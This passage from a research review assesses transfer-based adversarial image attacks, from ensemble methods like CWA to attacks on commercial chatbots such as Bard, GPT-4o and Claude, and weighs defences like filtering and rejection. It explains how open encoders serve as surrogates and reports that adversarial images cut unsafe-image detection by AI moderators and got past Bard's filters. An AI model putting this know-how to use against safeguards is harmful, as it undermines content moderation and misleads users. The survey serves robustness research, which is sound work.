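Two other results are harder to explain this way. CWA failed on one of its own surrogates about one time in eight, and its success against HGD fell by 20 points, whereas in the ResNet-only test MI-CWA had beaten MI against HGD by 83.6% to 75.4%. These results suggest that the attack may not have run as its designers intended. Wang and colleagues give a common step size of 1.6/255, or about 0.006, and leave the settings of individual attacks to their code. Chen and colleagues used twice that step and reported that success drops sharply below 0.01, because SAM's uphill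 step then starts to outweigh the downhill one. If Wang and colleagues applied the common step to CWA, they tested it in a range where its designers already knew it performed poorly. This is the best defence of CWA, but the benchmark paper does not give enough detail to confirm it.

*TransferBench*, a benchmark that Brau, Pintor and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, made a wider comparison of 13 ensemble attacks, including CWA, in 17 combinations of surrogates and targets. Here too, simply averaging the losses worked as well as the more complicated methods or better. Brau and colleagues attribute most of the success in earlier studies to surrogates that resemble the target, and report that the newer methods do worse than the baseline when the surrogates are mismatched. They consider attacks on robust models an open problem. The similarity of the surrogates also affects how much CWA adds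 to plain averaging.

The best independent result for CWA comes from a different task, telling AI-generated images from real ones. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) held out each of seven detectors in turn and attacked the other six together. These were the average success rates (%) on the held-out detector:

| Budget | Averaged losses | CWA |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| 16/255 | 81.7 | 89.6 |
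| 32/255 | 88.7 | 89.5 |

At the two smaller budgets, CWA did better on every held-out detector. Most of these detectors resembled ones in the ensemble. Three use the image encoder CLIP, three are built on ResNet-50, and Eddoubi and colleagues had retrained four on the same data. The largest gain at 8/255, from 53.8% to 93.7%, was on one of the ResNet-50 detectors. The smallest gain of more than three points, from 48.3% to 51.7%, was on an atypical detector that judges an image in patches of nine by nine pixels. Results in Chen and colleagues' appendix also suggest that gains are larger on detectors similar to those in the ensemble, although a held-out ConvNeXt detector gained 21 points with no other ConvNeXt in the ensemble.

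The comparison probably overstates CWA's advantage somewhat. The averaging attack used no momentum, and adding momentum alone raised success on ordinary classifiers from 69.8% to 82.1% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If CWA ran the same number of steps in its full form, the averaging attack also used half as many gradients. At 32/255, CWA had almost no advantage left, and on one CLIP-based detector it did much worse than averaging (70.9% against 88.9%).

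CWA has also had a small trial on speech recognition. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tests a defence against attacks that transfer between speech models, using MI-CWA as a stronger attack. On Polish speech, the defended version of Whisper Medium had a word error rate of 46.4% under MI-CWA and 44.1% under an attack from a single surrogate. MI-CWA raised the comparison model's error rate to 60.2%. On the defended model, MI-CWA gained only 2.3 points over the single surrogate despite using an ensemble, so it did not find much of a common weakness there.

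### Diverse surrogates and agreeing gradients

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse ensemble attacks with statistical learning theory and stress the diversity of the surrogates. This seems to conflict with CWA's aim of finding an image on which the surrogates agree.

Learning theory bounds a model's error on new data by its error on the training data plus a term that grows with the model's complexity and shrinks as the sample grows. In a transfer attack, the surrogates are the sample. Six surrogates count as six only if they are independent, however. Suppose the losses of any two surrogates on an image have the same variance and a correlation of ρ. The average over n surrogates then varies as much as an average over

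$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, six surrogates are worth 1.2 independent models. With ρ = 0.2 they are worth three. Near-copies of one network therefore tell the attacker little about an unfamiliar victim, however many of them there are.

An attacker can choose surrogate models that are diverse in this sense and then look for the image on which they differ least. These steps don't conflict, because diversity is a property of the set of models and agreement is measured at a particular image. Near-copies have similar gradients almost everywhere, so their agreement at one image is weak evidence that a different kind of model will have a similar gradient there. If the gradients of a ResNet and a robust transformer point to the same change to an image, that change is more likely to affect a third architecture.

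The more the surrogates differ, the fewer changes to an image work against all of them. The average cosines between gradients were small even after CWA, so the surrogates were still far from full agreement. CWA may work partly by targeting several groups of models at once, with some of the perturbation aimed at ResNets and some at robust transformers. That would be a more modest achievement than finding a weakness that all image classifiers share, but it would explain why the attack's gains depend so closely on which models are in the ensemble.

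### Whether flatness causes transfer

The ResNet-only test is some of the better evidence that flatness helps transfer, because adding SAM to MI improved transfer to architectures unlike any of the surrogates. But SAM also doubles the number of gradient computations and changes the optimization path, so the improvement may not be due to a flatter loss around the final image.

Theory only partly supports the claim that flat optima improve transfer, since the bound in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates* grows with the discrepancy between models as well as with sharpness. A flat minimum in the surrogate's loss doesn't help if the victim's loss has no minimum near that image. This seems to be why SAM's gains on adversarially trained models were small when every surrogate was an ordinary ResNet.

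Wang and colleagues tested several methods that seek flatness, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. For each attack, they averaged the results over the same 13 models, including ResNet-50, so the methods can be compared.

| Method | How it computes the update | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI | Gradient at the current image, with momentum | 38.3 |
| GNP | Penalizes the length of the gradient | 43.6 |
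| RAP | Uses the gradient at the worst nearby image | 53.6 |
| GRA | Averages gradients over sampled neighbours | 67.9 |
| PGN | Penalizes the length of the gradient, using sampled neighbours | 70.6 |
| MEF | Looks for the worst regions among sampled neighbours | 77.5 |

GNP and PGN both penalize the gradient's length, but their results differ by 27 points, which suggests that a small gradient at the final image is not what matters. GRA has no explicit penalty for sharpness and still comes within three points of PGN. GRA, PGN and MEF all sample many points around the image, so sampling seems to account for more of the improvement than the penalty does.

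The flatness explanation could still hold. Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood is equivalent to descending a smoothed version of the loss, and smoothing removes narrow valleys but keeps wide ones. GRA may therefore find flat regions even though it doesn't explicitly optimise for flatness. The comparison is evidence against the narrower claim that the slope or curvature at a single point predicts transfer. Flatness over a distance comparable to the differences between models is a more plausible cause, and SAM's uphill step tests only a very small neighbourhood.

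Methods that are not designed to find flat regions can transfer even better. OPS, which combines many image transformations with random perturbations, has the highest average in the benchmark's untargeted single-surrogate tests, 91.2%. It reached 88.9% against DiffPure using one ordinary ResNet-50, where CWA had reached 16.9% using four surrogates. OPS also averages over many altered inputs, so its success is consistent with the smoothing explanation, but equally consistent with the older idea that varied inputs stop an image from overfitting its surrogate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the flatness of the final image while holding the transformations and the number of gradients fixed.

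## 2023 to 2026: attacks on Bard and later commercial models, and what defenders can do

Chen and colleagues also tried their attack on Bard, a Google chatbot that had recently begun to accept images. Google kept Bard's weights secret, and Bard answered in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. The attack needed only a different loss, because of how such chatbots process images.

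### Open encoders as surrogates

A chatbot that accepts images is a multimodal model. It usually has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content), and a language model, which writes text based on that embedding. If the attacker changes the embedding enough, the text will be wrong whichever language model writes it. The attacker therefore needs surrogates only for the encoder, and good encoders are freely available. One is CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions and is part of many open multimodal models.

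With N open encoders $f_i$, the attacker looks for the image whose embeddings are furthest from those of the original:

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_i(x)-f_i(x_{nat})\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x-x_{nat}\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed up the ICLR paper with *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, which compared the embedding attack with one that used whole open chatbots as surrogates and tried to make them output a chosen sentence. The embedding attack made Bard misidentify the main object in 22 of 100 images, and the sentence attack did so in 10. They suggest that vision encoders resemble each other more than language models do. The sentence attack also had a harder goal, which may explain part of the difference.

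In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how closely encoders resemble each other, using 1,000 captioned images. Their measure is high when two encoders represent the same images as similar. They compared two CLIP encoders with two open multimodal models, LLaVA and InternVL, and found that some late layers matched more closely than the final layer, which most attacks use. Outsiders can't run this test on closed models, so the evidence for resemblance in those models is that the attacks work.

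### The Bard experiments

Chen and colleagues used 100 images and the encoders of three models (ViT-B/16, CLIP and BLIP-2). They sorted Bard's failures into misdescription, refusal, and "blindness", which apparently means Bard did not see what was in the picture.

| Failure (%) | SSA-CWA at 16/255 | SSA at 32/255 | SSA-CWA at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescription | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| Blindness | 27 | 36 | 38 |
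| Refusal | 4 | 1 | 4 |

They conclude that SSA-CWA beats SSA by a large margin. At 32/255, however, the gap in misdescription is eight images. If the two sets of answers are independent samples, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28\times0.72}{100}+\frac{0.20\times0.80}{100}}\approx0.060$$

or about 6 points. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −4 to +20 points, so chance alone could have produced it. Even if one adds up all three kinds of failure, the gap of 70% to 57% is just within sampling error.

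Both attacks probably started from the same 100 images, so a paired comparison might be more precise. If SSA-CWA alone had succeeded on ten images and SSA alone on two, the gap would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), but the published totals don't show how often only one attack succeeded. SSA-CWA was ahead in all three categories at 32/255, so it may well have a real advantage, but this test can't establish its size.

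The follow-up kept the same three encoders and a budget of 16/255 but ran the attack for 500 steps instead of ten. Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, and ignored errors about colour, number or background. They tested Bard in September 2023 and then used the same 100 images on three other chatbots. The error rate on clean images shows how often each chatbot fails without an attack.

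| Chatbot | Wrong, attacked (%) | Wrong, clean (%) | Rejected, attacked (%) | Rejected, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Bot | 86 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4V | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bing Chat | 26 | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| Bard | 22 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

These effects are far too large to be due to chance. Bard's 4-point lead over Bing Chat is well within sampling error, although Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four. Bing Chat rejected 30 of the attacked images because it detected noise in them. GPT-4V tended to give vague descriptions of such images instead, which Dong and colleagues think raised its error rate. They also found that adversarial images could sometimes get past Bard's filters for faces and toxic content.

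The follow-up used SSA-CWA throughout, so it shows that chatbots were vulnerable but not how much CWA contributed. It also suggests that the number of surrogates matters. In a test on 20 images, attacks crafted against a single encoder fooled Bard on at most one image, those against two encoders on two or three, and those against all three on four.

### More surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, took this much further. Huanran Chen, CWA's first author, was also a joint first author here. They made targeted examples with SSA-CWA at 8/255, using between one and 64 ordinarily trained classifiers, and tested them on seven others. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, T:

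$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C$$

Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much computation as the last. The slope α depends on the victim's architecture and the target label. The rule cannot hold indefinitely, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

Liu and colleagues motivate the rule with a theorem about surrogates drawn independently from one distribution. In its simplest form, the example's expected extra loss on new models is D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of surrogates. With 150,528 pixel values and 64 surrogates, this gives 1,176, but the measured losses were between about 0 and 10. The theorem concerns the limit as T grows indefinitely, and 64 is far too small to approximate that limit. The surrogates also weren't independent, since they included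 eight RegNets and seven VGGs. Liu and colleagues treat the theorem only as a sign of convergence, so the support for the logarithmic rule is empirical.

They also identified a problem with averaging many models, which they call gradient conflict. As they added surrogates, up to 30, the averaged gradient after ten steps of MI shrank towards zero. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because 30 gradients of length 1, all at right angles, average to a vector of length 1/√30, or about 0.18. The image still moves, since MI's steps have a fixed size, but when the gradients nearly cancel, small differences between them determine the direction of each step. CWA's averaged gradient did not collapse, probably because CWA visits the surrogates one at a time and gives their gradients equal length.

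Liu and colleagues overstate the result for MI when they describe it as complete stagnation. In their comparison of algorithms, MI's success rate also rose as the ensemble grew, but less than that of CWA or SVRE. The comparison is still some of the better evidence for CWA, and it used much larger ensembles than the benchmarks where plain averaging won.

To attack commercial chatbots, Liu and colleagues used 12 CLIP-type encoders to move each image's embedding towards that of a target picture, which showed a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. The averages below are calculated from the results for the five targets.

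| Victim | Average at 8/255 (%) | Average at 16/255 (%) | Car at 16/255 (%) | Cat at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6 | 85.6 | 52 | 99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.0 | 73.2 | 42 | 91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.6 | 77.8 | 50 | 92 |

These rates use the looser of two measures, in which a GPT model checks only whether the chatbot's description mentions the target. The stricter measure also counts the attack as a failure if the description mentions noise, poor quality or signs of editing. At 8/255, the stricter measure gave rates about 10 percentage points lower, but still above 30% for most targets. It is closer to the rate of undetected deception, because a user who reads that a picture looks distorted has some warning.

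Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should run larger experiments instead of designing intricate algorithms for a few surrogates, because adding surrogates kept improving results across victims, defences and attack algorithms. But their best results still depended on an algorithm that could handle a large ensemble, and later attacks have improved a great deal without adding surrogates.

### Attacks on the models of 2025 and 2026

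*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which averages three CLIP encoders with equal weight. Its main addition is to crop the adversarial image at random before each step and match the crop to the target image. M-Attack exceeded 90% success on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, and Li and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods, including SSA-CWA. Matching whole images brought the embeddings closest together on the surrogates but transferred worst, which in the training analogy is overfitting.

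Several attacks have since built on M-Attack. Nie and colleagues' version, O-Attack, matches several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last one, and randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the attack. It minimizes $-\hat\mu+\lambda\hat\sigma^2$ plus a similar term for captions, where $\hat\mu$ is the average match to the target over all surrogates and crops, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of that match. Penalizing the variance is close to CWA's aim of finding an image that works on every surrogate, although Nie and colleagues did not test this penalty separately.

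With the same three encoders, average success on six commercial models was 39.7% for M-Attack, 46.2% for a successor called FOA-Attack and 81.4% for O-Attack. O-Attack reached 60.0% with one encoder, and a fourth encoder raised it only to 82.2%. Going from one encoder to three therefore added 21.4 percentage points, which is consistent with the scaling study, but switching from M-Attack to O-Attack with three encoders added 41.7.

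*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on the most recent victim models. Its method, IAU-FOA, matches groups of image patches as well as the whole image, and varies brightness and colour as it runs. In August 2026 they tested it on 1,000 pairs of source and target images per model, with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

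| Victim | M-Attack-v2 (%) | IAU-FOA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 81.2 |

None of these studies covers GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, the newest commercial models. The two 2026 comparisons also leave out SSA-CWA, so they don't show how well CWA works on current models.

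The rates depend heavily on what counts as success. In most of this work, the victim model describes both the adversarial image and the target image, and another model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.5 usually counts as success. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5 mini 24% of the time with a threshold of 0.3, 3% with 0.7 and 1% with 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the best attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded 3.8% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6.

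A threshold of 0.9 is probably too strict, because two fair descriptions of the same picture can differ in wording and emphasis. But the low rates show that attackers usually impose the target's general subject and not its details. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *V-Attack* that M-Attack succeeded less than 10% of the time when it had to change three chosen things in one picture.

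### Why a low transfer rate does not prove robustness

A low success rate for a transferred attack doesn't prove that the victim is robust, because the attack may be weak. M-Attack had exceeded 90% on GPT-4o. In the O-Attack study, it reached only 29.1% on GPT-5.4, but O-Attack reached 77.2% on the same model with the same surrogates and budget. On Seed 2.0, none of the six older attacks exceeded 23.4%, while O-Attack reached 49.2%.

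The same caution applies to comparisons between generations of models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that an older attack on images and text together succeeded about 69% of the time on the small GPT-4.1 models, but only 33% and 47% of the time on GPT-5 nano and mini. It concludes that the GPT-5 models are more robust. They may be, but a new encoder that resembles the surrogates less would also lower the success rate, and a better attack might close the gap. Newer models are not always harder to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), one attack succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

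A targeted success rate also leaves out attacks that miss their target but still keep the model from describing the image properly. Li and colleagues examined the answers models gave when older attacks failed to impose their target. For SSA-CWA, 21% of these answers from GPT-4o were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", as were 29% from Claude 3.5 and 75% from Gemini 2.0.

A company can test its own model much better than outsiders can, because it has the weights. If white-box attacks designed to get around the model's defences also fail, that is far stronger evidence of robustness than failed transfer attacks alone. Outsiders have to rely on transfer, and the highest success rate they get from several strong attacks is a minimum estimate of the model's vulnerability.

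The failures can matter in practice. Nie and colleagues' 2026 study used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as image moderators. O-Attack cut the average share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarially trained models are useful to defenders, but publishing them may also help attackers. CWA's large gains on robust classifiers depended on robust surrogates, and were largest when one surrogate was a smaller version of the victim.

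Keeping robust models secret would not stop these attacks. In the scaling study, enlarging the ensemble raised the success rate against two adversarially trained classifiers by more than 20 points, even though all 64 surrogates were ordinary models. Both classifiers were trained with early forms of adversarial training, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

Both sets of results concern classifiers. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, the greatest risk comes from publishing the encoder a product uses, or a closely related one. Publishing an unrelated robust encoder would probably help attackers less, and would let other developers build on it.

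### Cleaning and rejecting images

Jia and colleagues tested six ways of cleaning an image before the model processes it. Three are simple operations: JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and median filtering, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood. Total-variation minimization is meant to smooth the image while keeping its edges, and ComDefend and DISCO use neural networks to remove perturbations. The table gives average success rates on six commercial models, with 100 image pairs per model.

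| Defence | M-Attack-v2 (%) | MPCAttack (%) | IAU-FOA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression | 55.7 | 64.0 | 80.3 |
| Fewer colour levels | 50.8 | 60.5 | 77.8 |
| Total-variation minimization | 49.5 | 56.7 | 73.7 |
| ComDefend | 37.0 | 39.3 | 61.8 |
| Median filter | 34.3 | 38.2 | 60.5 |
| DISCO | 29.7 | 38.2 | 58.7 |

The best defence, DISCO, cut the success rate of M-Attack-v2 by more than half but that of IAU-FOA by less than a third. Median filtering did almost as well and needs no trained network. Without a defence, all three success rates were about 10 points higher on these 100 pairs than on the full set of 1,000, so the reductions are more informative than the absolute rates.

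Cleaning probably works less well against the newer attacks because their perturbations look less like noise. Li and colleagues found that failed perturbations from older methods looked like uniform noise, whereas in Nie and colleagues' images, O-Attack's perturbations contain faint outlines of the target. A filter strong enough to erase such outlines may also erase real detail. The results in the table don't include accuracy on clean images, so they don't show how much this would hurt performance. An attacker who knows which filter a company uses could also optimize the image to survive it.

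Defenders could also reject suspicious images. In 2023, Bing Chat rejected 30% of the adversarial images and only 1% of the clean ones, but it still misdescribed 26 of the 70 adversarial images it accepted. Rejection also has to work against attackers who try to avoid it, and these adversarial images were not designed to look free of noise.

Having the model reason more before answering does not seem to help. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. They take this as a sign that reasoning can make the problem worse, but if they used about 100 images, a 6-point rise is within sampling error. Reasoning brings no clear improvement because the language model reasons from an embedding that the attack has already changed.
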